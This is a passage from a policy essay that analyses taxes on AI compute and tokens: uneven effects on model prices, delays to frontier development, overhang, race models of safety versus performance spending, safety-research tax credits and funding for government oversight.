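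OpenAI's prices this August show how unevenly such a charge would fall. They include a temporary cut for Sol, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Added by a 50-cent charge | Output price per million tokens | Added by a 50-cent charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | 13% | $20.00 | 2.5% |
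| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | 25% | $12.00 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | 250% | $1.20 | 42% |

Before July's price cut, input to Luna cost about $1, so the charge would have added 50 percent to the price. The cut would have raised that to 250 percent without any change in the law.

The charge would also raise prices by a larger percentage for some kinds of work than for others. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results). A 50-cent charge would almost quadruple the input price for translation but raise it by only 36 percent for search engine optimisation.

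A fixed charge can also block some uses permanently. Suppose the price per token for a given ability falls by a factor of 13 each year, and several companies are each waiting for the price to get low enough for them.

| Highest price the company would pay per million tokens | Delay from a 100% tax | Delay from a 50-cent charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 3.2 months | 1.3 months |
| $1.00 | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |
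| $0.60 | 3.2 months | 8.4 months |
| $0.50 or less | 3.2 months | Permanent |

Even if the model becomes free, the company that would pay no more than 50 cents can start using AI only if a better model can do the work with fewer tokens.

For customers who always move to the newest model, the fixed charge may never become a larger share of the bill. The average price that OpenRouter customers paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, because they used the savings to buy better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given level of performance became cheaper. If the price per token rises, the charge's share of the bill shrinks.

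### A rate that rises every year

A one-off tax, like a one-time cut in research compute, causes a single delay, so a government that wanted a slower pace would have to keep raising the rate. The table uses Epoch AI's frontier figures and the same assumption that total spending doesn't change.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax stays at 100% | 3 months behind | 3 months | 3 months |
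| The price including tax doubles every year | 100% tax, 3 months | 300% tax, 6 months | 700% tax, 9 months |
| The price including tax quadruples every year | 300% tax, 6 months | 1,500% tax, 12 months | 6,300% tax, 18 months |

Quadrupling the price every year would roughly halve the pace of progress. But the assumption about spending becomes hard to believe at such rates. A laboratory would probably close, move or persuade the legislature to repeal the tax long before it reached 6,300 percent.

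A fixed charge on each operation would automatically rise relative to the operation's price, though more gently. If the charge equalled today's price and chips kept improving at the current rate, it would be about seven times the price in five years, and the delay would grow from three months to nine.

Someone has to decide how fast the rate rises. Calero thinks officials may be too slow to react to each development, so he suggests automatic triggers or a path set in advance that officials can override. For a tax, a path set in advance would encourage developers to rush their training before each rise.

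### Overhang and the time that matters

A three-month delay is more useful at some times than at others. Calero calls the range of abilities just before models become seriously dangerous the "critical window", because preparation does the most good there. In this window, researchers can test safety methods on models that resemble the dangerous ones and use those models to help with the work. He argues that a slowdown should increase the time spent in this window.

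A policy that slows AI development may not cause a lasting delay if it ends too early, because developers can then use all the improvements in chips and algorithms made in the meantime at once. Epoch AI's figures imply that after a six-month pause in training, the same money would buy about twice as much effective compute as before. If budgets had also kept growing during the pause, developers could use about four times as much.

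The next table shows why timing matters. Without a tax, models would enter the window 12 months from now and leave it 12 months later. The calculation assumes developers catch up immediately when a tax ends, although in practice they would need time to train the new models.

| Policy | Models enter the window | Models leave the window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
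| 100% tax from now on | Month 15 | Month 27 | 12 months |
| 100% tax from now until month 12 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 100% tax from now until month 20 | Month 15 | Month 24 | 9 months |
| 100% tax from month 12 on | Month 12 | Month 27 | 15 months |
| Tax from month 12 on, with the price doubling every year | Month 12 | Month 28 | 16 months |

A permanent tax that starts today delays the window without making it longer. Ending the tax in month 20 shortens the window, because models enter it late but leave it when they would have without the tax. A tax lengthens the window only if it starts or rises after models have entered it.

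However, nobody knows exactly where the window begins or ends, and its boundaries are probably gradual, so Calero prefers limits that officials can tighten or relax, rather than a pause of fixed length. He also warns that extra time inside the window can do harm if nobody uses it to prepare, because thieves have longer to steal a dangerous model and more developers can build their own.

A tax builds up less overhang than a cap. If a cap froze frontier training for two years while only chips and software improved, developers could use 20 times as much effective compute on the day it ended. If their budgets also kept growing, they could use about 245 times as much. Under a constant 100 percent tax, developers' effective compute would keep growing throughout, so repealing the tax after two years would only double it.

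Calero therefore compares a tax to a pressure release valve. As AI becomes more valuable, companies are willing to pay more tax, and they release some of the pressure by building new models. The disadvantage is that the tax restrains them less and less, while a cap keeps the same limit.

But a cap becomes harder to enforce over time. If chips and software improve at the rates Epoch AI estimates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $220 million in a year, $50 million in two years and $11 million in three. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the cap, and they would gain more by doing so. Calero suggests that raising the cap slowly could relieve some of this pressure.

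Overhang may also shrink during a long slowdown. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making a lot of them, so if developers buy fewer chips for five years, chips may improve more slowly. If the gain in computing per dollar fell from 49 percent a year to 20 percent, a dollar would buy about 2.5 times as much computing after five years, instead of 7.3 times as much. If the tax discouraged the construction of data centres, developers would also have to build them after its repeal. Epoch AI estimates that a very large one takes about two years to build, so the delay could last well after the tax ended.

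### Measurements that would settle the size of the delay

The most important missing number is the price elasticity of a frontier laboratory's research compute, because the delay is proportional to it. Laboratories could supply some evidence from their own records of whether they ran fewer experiments or increased the budget when the price of chip-hours rose. Officials could also ask for the research plans that managers would approve at today's price and at twice that price, although a laboratory that opposed the tax would have a reason to exaggerate the difference.

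To predict how customers would respond to a tax, we need to know how much their total use changes when every model becomes more expensive. OpenRouter could measure this by varying its own fee, which Demirer and colleagues put at 5.5 percent on purchases of credit. For a year, it could charge some randomly chosen customers nothing and others 11 percent. The second group would use about 3 percent less than the first if the elasticity is 0.3, and about 11 percent less if it is 1.1. OpenRouter would also need to check how many customers had switched to buying directly from the model companies.

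A laboratory could also test how much its software progress depends on compute. It could randomly choose half of its research teams to receive half their usual compute for six months, then compare the improvements the two groups found. The delay from a 100 percent tax would be close to three months if the teams with less compute did almost as well, and closer to five if they found far fewer improvements.

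## Whether dearer computing makes AI developers more careful

A tax that delays dangerous models by a few months does more good if it also makes developers more careful, and less if they respond by cutting safety tests. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. In their model, several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

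performance = B × Xp^β

safety = A × Xs^α × performance^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B set how productive that compute is, while α and β set how quickly the results grow as the developer adds compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Safety is measured as odds, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance that the developer causes no disaster.

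A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

The reason is that a developer that buys less compute does less safety work but also builds a weaker system, which needs less of it. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Halving both kinds of compute then raises safety by about 19 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it by about 16 percent if θ is 0.5.

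That arithmetic illustrates the scaling but leaves out that developers also change how they divide their compute. The next table shows the full equilibrium of the race between two identical developers when the price of compute doubles. It assumes that each starts with odds of 9 to 1 and that a disaster would cause each a loss equal to half the value of the prize.

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
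| Change in compute for safety | −52% | −46% |
| Change in compute for performance | −45% | −53% |
| Change in the odds of causing no disaster | +7% | −11% |
| Chance that a developer causes no disaster | 90% to 90.6% | 90% to 88.9% |

In both cases, developers change how they divide compute between safety and performance, which offsets part of the effect. Where more expensive compute helps, they cut safety work more than performance, which reduces the gain.

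### How much safety work a stronger model needs

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the model, describes θ, the rate at which safety becomes more expensive, as critical to how developers will respond to prices. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, but their formulas define it in a way that researchers could measure. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute for performance and wants to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. With α and β at 0.5, it needs about 32 times as much safety compute if θ is 1.5, but only about 3 times as much if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes developers safer if safety work must take up a growing share of all compute as models improve.

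The evidence is indirect. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) mentions studies in which scores on safety tests closely followed general ability. Both findings suggest a low θ, which would mean that a tax on compute makes developers less safe. But Arbel interprets the studies he mentions as showing that companies can pass off ordinary progress as safety progress. A model that refuses harmful requests may still be hard to control once it can do research unattended, so θ could be low for everyday behaviour and high for loss of control.

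A laboratory could test this by training models of several sizes and recording how much safety compute each one needs to reach the same failure rate against the same attacks. The result would cover only the failures the test can detect.

### Leaders and followers

A tax with different rates for different companies works partly like a subsidy to whoever pays less. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety, but a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

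When θ is high, helping the weaker developer is worse for safety than helping the stronger one, because close rivals have more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for Calero's progressive tax, which slows the leaders and lets the followers catch up. But a higher price for computing would still make the leader safer when θ is high, so the net effect is unclear. Jensen and colleagues did not model a tax on the leader alone.

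Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't always help either. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising that developer is safer. But if the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. A secure lead gives that developer less reason to skimp on safety, while the more worried one won't skimp much even when it is behind.

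*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to another danger. A tax that leaves some companies further behind could make them less careful, even if it eases the pressure on the leader.

The model of Jensen and colleagues has other limits. Compute is the only input, and developers can't enter or leave the race. Everyone makes only one decision, so the model can't show what people might do with extra time. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by simulating the race at many chosen settings and did not prove them.

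### Whether safety needs chips or time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adds a timeline in which three laboratories pass through a dangerous period, starting when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ending when it surpasses the best human scientists. Safety knowledge builds up each month and lowers the danger at every later stage. Half of the normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest depends on the share of its compute that a laboratory gives to safety, regardless of how much compute it has.

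A tax that cut all of a laboratory's compute equally would therefore not slow safety learning in Gan's model, whereas it would directly reduce safety work in the model of Jensen and colleagues. The results differ because safety research depends mainly on time in Gan's model and mainly on compute in the other. Writing laws, training inspectors and doing much of the outside research on released AI models mostly take time, but testing safety methods on the largest AI models takes compute.

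Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. On Gan's figures, a three-month delay, about what a 100 percent tax might achieve, would lower that chance to roughly 68 percent. But delay can also add danger, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. If nobody used the extra time to learn about safety, a slower pace would make a catastrophe more likely.

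A laboratory might also protect its lead by taking compute away from safety. In Gan's model, cutting safety's share of compute from 5 percent to 2.5 percent would slow the laboratory's learning by about 15 percent. A tax on all research compute gives the laboratory some reason to make such a cut, because it pays the same rate on a safety experiment as on one that will make money. Faivre and Cen add that companies may treat a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on.

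A moderate tax may not change much. In Gan's model, arriving a month sooner raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, before accounting for the added danger. If that payoff is $1 trillion, the month is worth $27.5 billion. A tax that takes a few billion dollars a year, no matter how fast the laboratory goes, leaves most of the incentive to race.

### Fewer laboratories

A flat tax is easiest for rich companies to pay, so it could leave fewer laboratories in the race. In race models, having fewer competitors can reduce danger, though people usually consider it a drawback of the tax.

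| Laboratories in Gan's model | Share of compute for making models more capable | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When a laboratory has more rivals, it gains more by getting ahead and bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed.

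They also find that giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether that AI is safer or more dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level. A tax that shrank every company's resources would therefore always delay powerful AI, but could make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of companies.

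These results are a weak reason to want concentration. Gan's model leaves out customers' losses, and the catastrophe it models is AI escaping control, so it doesn't count what a company might do with AI that nobody else could match. Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits. This could return some of the gains to the public where scarce chips, power and talent keep rivals out, but it wouldn't restore competition.

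### Punishing unsafe work or rewarding safe work

A tax on compute falls on careful and careless developers alike. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied measures that treat the two differently. In their model, two teams race for a large prize, and a team that skips safety precautions works faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

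Suppose two competing teams can each work 1.5 times as fast by skipping precautions. If the risk of disaster from doing so is above 78 percent, they choose safety without outside pressure. If it is below 33 percent, both do better by taking the risk. Between those limits, both would do better if they were careful, but each has a reason to skip precautions. When the prize is large, the limits depend only on how many times faster a team works without precautions, so a tax that slowed both teams by the same proportion would not change them.

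The punishment in this model comes from other teams rather than from a government tax. A careful team slows a careless one, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself. This reduces unsafe work in the middle range, even when the careful team loses as much speed as the careless one. But very effective punishment also discourages risks below 33 percent, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with a careful team, don't have that side effect. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when people know it is high.

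The argument for preferring rewards depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk, which doesn't fit a catastrophe. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, a 30 percent risk would not be acceptable, and discouraging it would not be over-regulation.

### Credits for safety research

Several proposals would use the tax system to reward safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, say AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They argue that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable, which suits a government that doesn't want to slow its own companies. Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, describes a harsher part of the plan, which would raise taxes on companies that deploy unsafe systems and give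 the money to independent safety research.

The credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had enough money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks AI laboratories also have enough money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured, but left it with 1 or 2 percent. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, and regulators could test whether a drug worked.

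Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for spending in eight areas, including alignment, data privacy and fairness. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million and earns a $10 million credit.

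Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax. At the American corporate rate of 21 percent, that would save the developer $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save the full $10 million. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, a developer that raises that spending from $40 million to $41 million receives $10.25 million for the extra $1 million. A credit on only the increase would cost the government $250,000 but give the developer much less reason to apply.

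An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a laboratory that owes no income tax because it makes no profit. Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit in cash or sell it. A government that taxes research compute could instead subtract the credit from that tax, which a laboratory would owe whether or not it made a profit.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the chips for extra safety work should come from serving customers or from other research. Taking them from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. In one example, doing so reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if laboratories do more of the safety work early, when what they learn can protect every later stage. Taking chips from other research slows development, which gains time but delays the benefits of better models. Gan estimates that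 taking them from other research sacrifices less if a laboratory uses more than 64 percent of its compute for research. One frontier company's accounts indicate that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

### What counts as safety work

A company that gets money for safety research has a reason to label more of its research as safety research. The line between safety research and product development is unclear even to honest researchers, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

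Arbel replies that laboratories already have every reason to improve their models, so scheming to divert a modest credit would gain them little and could damage their reputations. This argument is persuasive for a small credit but not for an exemption from a heavy tax. Relabelling $100 million of research would earn a company $25 million under a 25 percent credit. Under the invented schedule for Calero's tax, a frontier laboratory would save $150 million if safety work were exempt. Officials would therefore have to check exemptions more carefully under a heavier tax.

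Requiring publication, as the AI Futures Project's plan does, makes cheating less attractive but also discourages real work that a company has good reasons to keep secret, such as a study of how its model could help someone build a weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow companies to redact such findings, but an official would then have to judge the redacted parts.

A government could reward safe products instead of research. Arbel suggests giving customers a credit of perhaps 10 percent on tokens from models that pass a safety certification, or 50 cents on a model that costs $5 per million tokens. Customers switch between companies more readily than they give up AI, so a small price difference could change which models they choose more than a general tax would reduce their use of AI. The credit would also affect foreign companies that want American customers. But if scores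 on safety tests mostly rise with general ability, the credit would go to the most capable models. It would also make AI cheaper overall unless the government taxed uncertified models.

In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes taxing each AI program according to the harm it does. Officials would score the program on measures such as how often it invents facts or how much copyrighted text its developer used, and a worse score would mean a higher tax. They could change the measures as the technology changed. Like Irwin and colleagues, Avi-Yonah would collect the tax where the users are.

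Avi-Yonah would treat the program as a legal person inside its own company to separate it from its owner's other business. That would make the tax easier to target but could weaken liability, since the owner could lose only what it had put into that company. He limits the plan to existing AI. The plan suits frequent, visible harms much better than rare catastrophes, because a program could have an excellent score until the day it caused a catastrophe.

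### Paying for oversight

A tax that pays for inspectors can improve safety even if it doesn't slow anyone down, so its value doesn't depend on θ. Faivre and Cen report that the US Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The $900 million that OpenAI would have owed for 2024 under the invented schedule could fund CAISI at $10 million a year for 90 years.

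There is precedent for making an industry pay for its own supervision, since fees on tobacco companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco regulation. Faivre and Cen note that the law would have to reserve the money for oversight, or the government could spend it on anything. They also point out that the US Senate can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. A small tax with reserved revenue might therefore pass when a safety law could not, although inspectors would still need legal powers to enter a laboratory or stop a dangerous project.

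A government may be able to spend much more than this usefully. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $300 billion, or 30 times what Mark Cuban expects his token tax to raise. Jones's result depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which is as uncertain as θ.
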